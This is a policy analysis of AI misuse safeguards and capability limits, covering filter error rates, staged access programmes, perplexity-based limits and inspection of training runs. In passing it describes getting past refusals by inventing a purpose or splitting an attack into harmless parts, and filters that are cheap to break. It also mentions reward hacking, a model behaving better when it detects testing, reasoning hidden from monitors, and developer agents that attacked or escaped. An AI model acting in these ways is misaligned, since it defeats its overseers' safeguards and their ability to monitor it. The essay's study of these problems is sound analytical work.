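The average effect of blocking a request can matter as much as the shares of harmful and legitimate requests blocked. When a filter wrongly stops a security engineer, she may lose a minute if she only has to reword the question, or two weeks if she has to apply for approval. Stopping a criminal may prevent the crime, or he may just switch to another company's model.

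The ratios leave out some wider effects. Restrictions can keep academics from examining the models that most need scrutiny, but stopping misuse can also make legitimate use more valuable. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would receive 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it, which would make email much less useful.

Society usually deals with harmful acts afterwards, by limiting the damage or punishing the culprit, because by then people know more about what somebody did and why. Anderljung and Hazell prefer this approach for AI too. They support restrictions beforehand when the later remedies work badly, the harm is very large, or the restriction can be precise. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions, since missile defence is difficult and may make a confrontation more likely. Very large harm can justify a restriction even if the benefits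 are larger, because it is then worth the effort of designing a more precise one.

They suggest offering drug-design software that can also propose poisons only as an online service that withholds highly toxic compounds, with an approval process for scientists who work on countermeasures. They doubt that a developer could block the writing of deceptive emails, and would have it log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them.

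### A filter and a million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful. These figures are invented, but any filter that wrongly blocks some legitimate requests has this problem when harmful requests are rare enough.

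The filter blocks about 105 legitimate requests for every harmful one, so it is worthwhile only if the average harmful request would do at least 105 times as much damage as a legitimate one does good. If a legitimate request is worth $5 to the user, the break-even point is about $526 of harm. A $10,000 theft per harmful request would be well above that threshold, but an offensive joke would not reach it.

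| Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Harmful requests that get through | Legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 5 | 105 |
| 99% | 1% | 1 | 101 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 5 | 11 |

A developer worried about ordinary crime gains most by reducing false alarms, but when the risk is a pandemic, the harmful requests that get through matter more, because even one may be too many.

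The 1% average doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. A filter for cyberattacks will rarely block a request for a recipe, but if 20,000 of the requests come from legitimate security work and all the false alarms fall on them, the filter blocks half of what defenders ask for. A service can therefore refuse as many safe security requests as Saebo and colleagues found and still have a very low error rate across all its traffic.

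Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is about 51%. A filter that catches 95% of attempts but judges each request separately therefore protects much less against a persistent attacker than against someone who tries once.

### Refusals, filters, monitoring and missing knowledge

Developers typically train a model to refuse by writing a policy and then showing the model examples based on it, according to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026). A refusal can still offer some help. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a widely used set of web-programming tools. If the model declines, it offers defensive alternatives, such as a program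 that checks for vulnerable versions. Such a program is enough for a company that wants to know whether it has the flaw, but not for a tester who has to prove that an outsider could exploit it.

Refusals are unreliable when they depend on a user's stated purpose, because users can lie about it, as the espionage group GTG-1002 did. Linder and colleagues found that three frontier models refused a request but complied with one that asked for the same actions with a different introduction.

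Misuse classifiers are separate programs that inspect the request, the answer or both. A developer can update them without retraining the main model and choose what happens when they flag something. *What Is Claude Mythos?* (Quick Online Tips, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and that Fable passes sensitive cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker Opus model. The weaker model may still give the user a useful answer.

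Early filters were crude. The filter on OpenAI's DALL-E 2 once blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Filters have improved since, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for security professionals, warns that even approved users may find permitted work blocked. The guide gives no error rate, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above with Anthropic's real figures. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 with classifiers to all paying users in November, but at the end of the month it postponed the general release of more capable models until the classifiers improve.

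Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. Suppose each account makes 20 requests, the filter from the example checks each request, and the developer investigates any account with three or more alarms. An account that makes only harmful requests would almost certainly reach three. If false alarms were independent, only about one legitimate account in 1,000 would. But they are not, because a professional who tests companies' defences may set off the filter every day. Investigators therefore need to know who the user is as well as how many alarms there were.

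Monitoring also requires records. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its programme, though it exempts some organisations. This condition may deter companies with confidential code or patients' data. Attackers can spread their work over several accounts or AI companies, so no single developer sees the pattern. Anderljung and Hazell add that detection works best when its details are secret, as with the location of speed cameras. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check that the monitoring works.

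Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data changes the model itself, so it is strictly a reduction in capability rather than a safeguard. The protection lasts longer than a filter's, but every user loses access to the knowledge. Even a vaccine researcher the developer fully trusts can't get help that depends on it unless the developer trains a second model.

Removing training data also does not prevent a model from developing abilities from the data that remains. Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software, for example, grew out of general coding ability. A model that can read scientific papers may also be able to use a document that was never in its training data. Removing data is therefore more promising for withholding specialised facts about pathogens than for preventing cyberattacks.

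### Who gets the less restricted models

Staged access depends on who the user is, which can help when an attacker and a defender would send the same request. It also means that a strict public filter hinders defenders less, because they have another way to do their work. The companies' programmes differ considerably in whom they admit.

| Programme | Who qualifies | Who decides | Who is left out |
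|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations whose software many others depend on | Anthropic, working with the US government on expansion | Most companies, and individuals |
| Cyber Verification Program, defence tier | Security teams and individual researchers | Anthropic | Users of the free plan, and work that is mainly offensive |
| Cyber Verification Program, two higher tiers | Organisations that test defences by attacking them | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Individuals, and firms without proof of experience |
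| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Adults with a verified identity, companies and governments | OpenAI | People who need fewer refusals on the strongest models |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | OpenAI | Individuals, with rare exceptions |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with a business agreement, and US university laboratories | OpenAI | Individual scientists, and foreign laboratories without an agreement |

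Project Glasswing's first 50 or so partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic announced about 150 more, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It is sensible to start with such organisations, but Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the best cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, Glasswing's 200 or so partners would be about 0.1% of the total.

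The Cyber Verification Program accepts smaller applicants. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards can join the defence tier, which includes Mythos, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The "red team" tier, for organisations that simulate attacks, allows up to 75 users, and review takes at least two weeks. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and evidence of recent work. The top tier allows 25 users and covers tests on systems such as power grids. These caps limit how many people could misuse the access if a criminal infiltrated an approved firm.

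OpenAI is stricter with individuals. They can join Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some models, but Blue alone leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A volunteer who is the sole maintainer of an important program can apply to use Mythos for defensive work, but can't normally get the same freedom with OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It also bars approved users from extending Daybreak to their customers, though it has a separate programme for partners who want to do so.

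GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for the life sciences, was at first open only to vetted business customers in the United States, such as Moderna and Amgen, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two later tiers. "Discovery" offers an older model for everyday scientific work, with closer monitoring, while "Research" offers the newest model to a limited number of organisations. In *Request access*, the application form for the research preview, OpenAI asks for research with a clear public benefit, protection against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety.

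These terms favour large institutions that already have compliance staff. A small public-health laboratory abroad might do more good with the model than a large drug company, yet have more trouble proving that it qualifies. Approved users can still lose access. OpenAI has a separate programme for biology work with ordinary models, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and lets the company suspend them at its sole discretion, without a refund. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion. The companies need to act quickly against misuse, but they also sell the models, so outsiders have reason to want a say in whom they admit.

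Vetting confirms identity and experience better than it confirms intentions. An ordinary gang would probably struggle to produce certified testers and client references, but a state-backed group might set up a real company or recruit someone inside an approved one. Passwords can also be stolen, so both companies require extra account security.

Anthropic is also trying to give defenders the results of a model's work without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return a list of patches or an alert. The user can't ask the model to write an exploit. This could help a hospital that would never qualify for Glasswing, because it only has to buy the product. But a detailed report of a flaw can help an attacker as well as the program's owner,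 so much depends on whether the product can confirm that customers own the code they scan.

### Judging a request by its content

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security laboratory Irregular, want developers to stop deciding by topic or by the user's stated purpose. A ban on a whole topic blocks too many defenders, while a stated purpose is easy to invent. They propose rating the technical substance of each request on five properties:

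- how much of an attack the answer would complete;
- how much harm that attack could do;
- how much expertise the answer would supply;
- how much the answer could improve security;
- how often legitimate users make such requests.

Checking a company's code for common flaws contributes little to an attack, even though an intruder might make the same request. Writing an exploit for each flaw on request contributes meaningfully. If the user then asks the model to find vulnerable targets and attack them, a model that complied would carry out nearly the whole crime. A topic filter might treat all three requests as "vulnerability research".

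The technical setting of a request can also affect how experts rate it. Linder and colleagues compare two requests to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. Both fall into the same category under three standard ways of classifying attacks, but the experts rated the Windows request as less risky, simpler and much more common among legitimate users.

Even with better ratings, a company must still decide which requests to permit. One sample policy permits only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would refuse both the Windows and the Cisco request, because the experts rated the defensive benefit of both as negligible. A more permissive policy could distinguish between them using the other properties. Under the proposal, a company would have to state explicitly how much defensive work it is willing to lose.

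Experts rated the requests by hand and sometimes disagreed, and Linder and colleagues do not provide an automatic system that could rate millions. Their method also rates each request separately, so it can miss an attack that someone has divided into harmless-looking parts, as GTG-1002 did. Linder and colleagues therefore recommend adding controls that evaluate several requests together, and suggest giving more freedom to users with a verified identity.

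A request's content is most useful for identifying harmful use when legitimate users rarely need the dangerous answer. Few people need detailed help with making a pathogen more harmful, so a developer can refuse it to the public and vet the few scientists who need it. Many cybersecurity defenders need working exploits to test their own systems, and a thief may make the same request. Content is least useful for identifying fraud, where the harmful message may be identical to an honest one.

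### Uneven protection between companies

The safeguards on one company's model protect the public only if criminals can't get the same help elsewhere. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared the safeguards of leading models for the safety organisation FAR.AI and found large differences between companies and between kinds of danger. Some defences were strong, while others were quick and cheap to break. Good results did not prove that a model was secure, because the tests covered only some known weaknesses.

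The company with the weakest safeguards can greatly affect whether a criminal gets help. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models. Four of them each stop a given criminal 95% of the time, and the fifth stops him 20% of the time. If the chances are independent and he tries all five, they all stop him only about 16% of the time. If the fifth company matched the others, that figure would rise to about 77%.

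This is a good argument for a common minimum standard, which FAR.AI has proposed. Timm and colleagues believe that the weaker companies could meet it by adopting defences that others already use and have described publicly. Until they do, their failures are poor evidence that today's models cannot be protected. The stronger companies' results also give little reason to expect the same methods to be adequate for much more capable models.

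### Open weights and the developer's own agents

None of these safeguards lasts once a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can remove the filters, train away the refusals and restore the missing knowledge, and nobody monitors their accounts. Because a release cannot be undone, Anderljung and Hazell think governments may sometimes need to require that developers offer a high-risk model only through a controlled service.

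Open models also make the safeguards on closed ones less valuable. In the million-request example, suppose 40% of the criminals the filter stops can get the same help from an open model. The filter then prevents 57 harmful acts instead of 95 but still blocks 9,999 legitimate requests, or about 175 for each act prevented. A halt would have the same weakness, since criminals could turn to models from developers outside it, and it would also deny the stronger model to everyone under the halt.

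In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, Anthropic's filters and vetting will have given defenders limited time to repair their systems. Restricting publication of the most dangerous models' weights could extend that time without stopping developers from training such models, but only if foreign developers also complied.

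Vetting customers also doesn't protect against a developer's own agents, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. A model can be most dangerous before its release, because testers may have to turn off its filters to find out what it can do, as AISI did with Astra. Monitoring the agent's actions and testing it in a closed environment can reduce this risk. If these measures can't contain a more capable agent, the developer has a reason not to run it at all, even if criminals could be kept from misusing the finished product.

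## Whether a capability limit can be defined and enforced

Capability has no natural unit, so anyone who wants to limit it has to measure something else. People have proposed training computation, scores on tests of the finished model, and log-perplexity, which is a pretrained model's average error in predicting the next piece of text.

| Yardstick | When it gives a reading | How a developer could stay within the limit | What it misses |
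|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | Find more efficient methods, or move work into runs that don't count | Better methods, and longer reasoning in use |
| Task tests | After training | Test with weak tools, or train the model to do badly | Abilities that nobody tests |
| Log-perplexity | After pretraining | Make the model predict worse without making the product worse | Gains from later training |

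### Training computation

Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and developers know roughly how large a run will be before they start it. Two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, therefore define a frontier model using a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Developers who exceed this threshold have extra safety duties, but neither law prohibits larger runs.

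On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish thinks that threshold would affect Anthropic more than most rivals because its training is more efficient. Outsiders can't check his figures, but a company has little reason to make up figures that invite more regulation.

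Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. MIRI uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations offsets about two years of progress. A regulator who wanted to hold capability constant would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, and would sometimes guess wrong. The Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) says that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run.

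Kaplan adds that computation is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. This suggests limiting a company's whole research effort instead of its largest training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips and publish the share of computing that goes into making models more capable. In the paper's example, pacing reduces that share from 66% to 20%. Progress would then fall to 30% of its former rate if research speed were proportional to computing, or to 55% if it rose only with the square root of computing.

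Under such a cap, a company would want to call its capability research something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. The safest definition would count everything a company does, but Westover and Sheffield exempt some safety research and product development so that companies can put the remaining computing to good use. They also exempt use by outside customers so that power and knowledge don't stay inside the companies. Dual use makes such exemptions hard to police, because a company that trains a model to find flaws for defenders also makes it better at attacking.

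### Tests of the finished model

Task tests more closely measure the capabilities people hope for or fear. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Unlike log-perplexity, such a score reflects capabilities a model gained after pretraining.

Tests become obsolete quickly, though, as AISI found with its hardest simulated network. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A limit set at the maximum score on an old test can't distinguish a model that barely reaches that score from one far more capable.

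Tests can also overstate progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that models can only handle much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, partly because benchmark designers choose tasks with a clear right answer. A limit based on benchmarks might therefore stop a model that is less useful than it looks. The finding is less reassuring about misuse, because breaking into a server has a clear measure of success, much like a benchmark task.

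By the time anyone can test a finished model, a thief may already have taken its weights, or an agent may have escaped.

### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in an OpenAI post on 22 November 2026. He describes pretraining as building a compressor, a program that has found enough regularities in text to predict what comes next. Developers then use prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to draw out the resulting abilities. If most new abilities begin in pretraining, measuring how well a model predicts text should give warning of them even when nobody has thought to test for them.

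Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that number. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a perplexity of 2.7 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely options.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
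|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model used for mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Expected next change | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not pass the first limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. He also wants developers to agree, by the time they first use such models, on how to evaluate them and how to challenge the safety case for each.

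He sees urgency because AI may soon improve pretraining. Having watched OpenAI's models suddenly solve one open mathematical problem after another, he thinks a similar run of pretraining advances is conceivable as early as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but not fast enough to keep up with those advances.

OpenAI may be close to the range he describes. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted trends to the log-perplexity values OpenAI disclosed, excluding its unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. At the faster rate, another model would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months. At the old rate, reaching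 0.70 would take nearly a year and a half.

The faster trend rests on less than a year of data, and people disagree about its cause. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. If so, the rapid fall may be a one-off. Pachocki largely agrees about the cause, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed to the design of the newest models.

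The proposal does not specify the first limit. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays Reuters' observation that the proposal also doesn't settle the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Without such predictions, whoever sets the limit might choose 0.70 when the next dangerous ability appears at 0.71, which would be too late.

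### One company's code as a test

OpenAI's values come from a test on its own codebase, which it kept out of the training data. Testing on code makes sense for measuring how well models program, but it may be a poor guide to their knowledge of pathogens. Pachocki acknowledges that older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on too little code for the test to reflect their general ability.

Other companies use different text and divide it into pieces differently. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divided text from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Suppose a company switches to longer pieces, so that the same text contains 10% fewer of them. A model that predicts the whole text as well as before will have a log-perplexity of 0.84 per piece instead of 0.76, which puts it back above a limit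 of 0.80. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of pieces would solve this problem, but companies would still have to use the same text.

PYMNTS reports similar doubts from Microsoft's AI chief, who says the companies' scores aren't directly comparable, and from Google DeepMind researchers, who point out that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. An independent evaluator could make the scores comparable by collecting new text, keeping it secret and testing every company's model on it. The researchers' point about accuracy is true but less important, because a limit is supposed to measure power, and an inaccurate model can still be dangerous.

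### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own values. He shares Pachocki's aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight and considers pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) an excellent research tool. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Anthropic's curve also became steeper in 2026, according to 机器之心. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a loss of 0.279 two years later. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, Fable 5.2 0.237 in November, and an unreleased model from the same month 0.225. These losses can't be compared with OpenAI's. Fable 5.2's loss is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, yet the two have similar scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI (179.4 and 176.4).

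Kaplan's first drawback is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 show how large that gain can be.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz also notes that log-perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Such a limit would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

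Pachocki had listed this weakness himself, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, the difference between prediction and any practical task, and the unknown minimum log-perplexity that a model could reach. That minimum is above zero because text contains some real randomness. Near it, a small improvement in prediction might bring a large gain in ability, so successive limits would have to be closer together.

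The second drawback is that developers could easily make pretraining loss worse on purpose. They could change how they reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) near the end of pretraining, add another training objective, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so the company wouldn't necessarily lose sales. Making a finished model score badly on broad capability tests is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors. Kaplan's comparison is fair, though a developer might still run the tests with weaker tools than its customers have.

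Finally, Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might make them more dangerous. Anthropic trains models in thousands of simulated environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score by any means. In Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, the company's smallest recent model scored 3.19, and three successively larger ones scored 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67.

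This evidence is weak because it covers only four models, and the largest was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only during the audit. OpenAI fears the opposite danger, that a stronger pretrained model can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts that this happens but thinks the monitoring models can improve too. Neither company has shown which danger grows faster.

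Kaplan would replace a single threshold with several measures. He would keep loss as an early warning and add broad capability scores, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how closely people supervise it. He would also keep the outside evaluators and the waiting period that Amodei proposed. This is a better design than a limit on loss alone. Pachocki also asked for "other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree mainly about how heavily to weigh loss.

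A combination of measures would still need a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each of three independent measures detects 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Stopping a model when any measure flags it would catch 94% of the dangerous models but also stop 27% of the safe ones. Requiring all three to flag it would almost never stop a safe model but would catch only 22% of the dangerous ones.

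### How much harm would arrive anyway

Even a well-designed limit binds only those who accept it. The best open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones in general ability, and in July they were four to seven months behind on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks. These figures allow a rough estimate of λ, the share of added harm that those who do not accept the limit would still cause.

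Suppose that the leaders stop for T months while outsiders, who start L months behind, keep improving at the leaders' former pace. Suppose also that harm at any moment is proportional to how far the best available model exceeds today's. For a halt longer than the lag,

λ = (1 − L/T)²

| Length of halt | λ if outsiders are 4 months behind | λ if they are 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11% | 0% |
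| 1 year | 44% | 17% |
| 2 years | 69% | 50% |
| 5 years | 87% | 78% |

In the invented example at the start, a halt was worthwhile only if λ was below 45%. With a four-month lag, a one-year halt would barely meet that condition, and a two-year halt would not.

However, outsiders might slow down without leaders to copy. Some train their models on the answers of stronger ones (distillation), and all can learn from what the leaders publish. If outsiders improved at half the leaders' former pace, λ for a two-year halt with a four-month lag would fall from 69% to 22%. How much outsiders depend on leaders therefore matters more here than the exact lag, and nobody has measured that dependence well.

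The table is also too favourable to a halt for criminals who use only open-weight models, since they never had the leaders' best models. If the halt doesn't cover open developers and they keep their pace, these criminals get the same models at the same time as they would without a halt, so for them λ is 100%. Extending the limit to open developers would hinder these criminals more than stopping another closed model would.

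Policy researchers call the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread the adaptation buffer. During this time, only a few developers have the capability, and defenders can prepare for it. The buffer begins when a developer first has the model, which can be well before the public learns of it. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with almost the same pretraining loss as Fable 5.2, which it released that November. If an open model matched Fable 5.2 four months after its release, the buffer would be about seven months, and defenders who learned of the capability only at release would miss the first three. Developers can give defenders that time by telling them about new capabilities early, without slowing development.

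As training costs fall, more developers can match existing models. At the rate MIRI cites, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years and $1.2 million in four, if the price of computing stayed the same. A limit on the leading developers would not stop these costs from falling, although it might slow the research that lowers them.

Gains after pretraining would also continue unless the limit covered them. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 came with almost no change in log-perplexity, and anyone with enough computing power can apply further reinforcement learning to an open model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord expects this source of improvement to become expensive. Using data from OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimates that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much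 computing power when the model answers. Most further gains would then require longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they use the model. That cost might deter a fraudster who sends a million messages, but it is unlikely to deter a state that wants to break into one power company.

### Voluntary promises and legal powers

The widest commitment among American companies so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. The companies promised to develop safety standards under the accord, and Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, wants to use that promise as a starting point for discussing perplexity. That would give the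 accord a numerical limit, but the only consequence for a company that exceeded it would still be embarrassment.

A federal law could do more than the June executive order, which gives the government no power to stop a model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposed legislation would let a regulator ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. Companies would also have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. A ban on release would not prevent harm from the developer's own agents, so the regulator would also need power over training and internal use, and would have to know about unannounced models.

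US state and federal laws don't bind developers in China. Axios reported that on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November. An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other. It doesn't limit what either country may build, although officials who meet regularly could later negotiate such a limit.

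### Why rivals might defect

A developer has an incentive to break a limit that everyone else obeys. Suppose a forbidden model would earn it $20 billion and the fine is $30 billion. Breaking the limit is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above 67%. Countries can't fine each other so easily. Their main threat is to resume development themselves, which may not deter a government that believes a few months' lead would be decisive.

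Fear of a rival can also keep a country from accepting a limit. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large that lead would have to be. Nobody had a clear answer, and they wanted stricter export controls first to widen the US lead. She notes that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet people keep describing China as catching up. She attributes this to anxiety about losing a race, which makes selective evidence of China's strengths persuasive.

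Her argument is convincing about the politics. If officials never consider a lead large enough, better measurements won't make a limit acceptable to them, and widening the lead first may speed up the development they say they want to slow. But a government could still reasonably worry about a secret Chinese programme that public evaluations don't cover, and inspection addresses that worry better than another benchmark.

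### Whether inspectors could check

One argument that inspection is feasible is that few companies make the necessary equipment. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, so governments could register new chips at the factory and check where they go. Large data centres are also easy to spot.

How conspicuous a training run would be depends on the limit. The table assumes a 90-day run on chips like Nvidia's H100, which perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumes the developer gets 40% of that in practice. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

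| Size of the training run | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | About 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

Inspectors could hardly miss the first site, but the third needs no more power than a large office building. Newer chips would make every site smaller, as would each cut in the permitted size of a training run, so a limit that is easy to check now will become harder to check each year.

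Outside estimates cited by gw put the largest training runs at three to four months, so a monthly inspection could find a forbidden run before it finished. The country or company running it would then have lost months of computing without getting a complete model, while its rivals would have lost little by waiting.

Even after finding a data centre, inspectors would need records of what its chips do, since the same chips can serve customers one day and train a model the next. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic logging system isn't robust enough if companies try to cheat, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. The records could also show whether a company had waited before using a new model for research, which would partly answer Tech Trenches' complaint that nobody can check Anthropic's 14-day rule.

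An error of 6% may be acceptable for slowing a company's research as a whole, but it is too large for a strict limit on single runs. If a company with 100,000 such chips hid 6% of its computing for 90 days, it could complete a run of about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the threshold Anthropic recommends and 19 times the highest level in MIRI's draft treaty.
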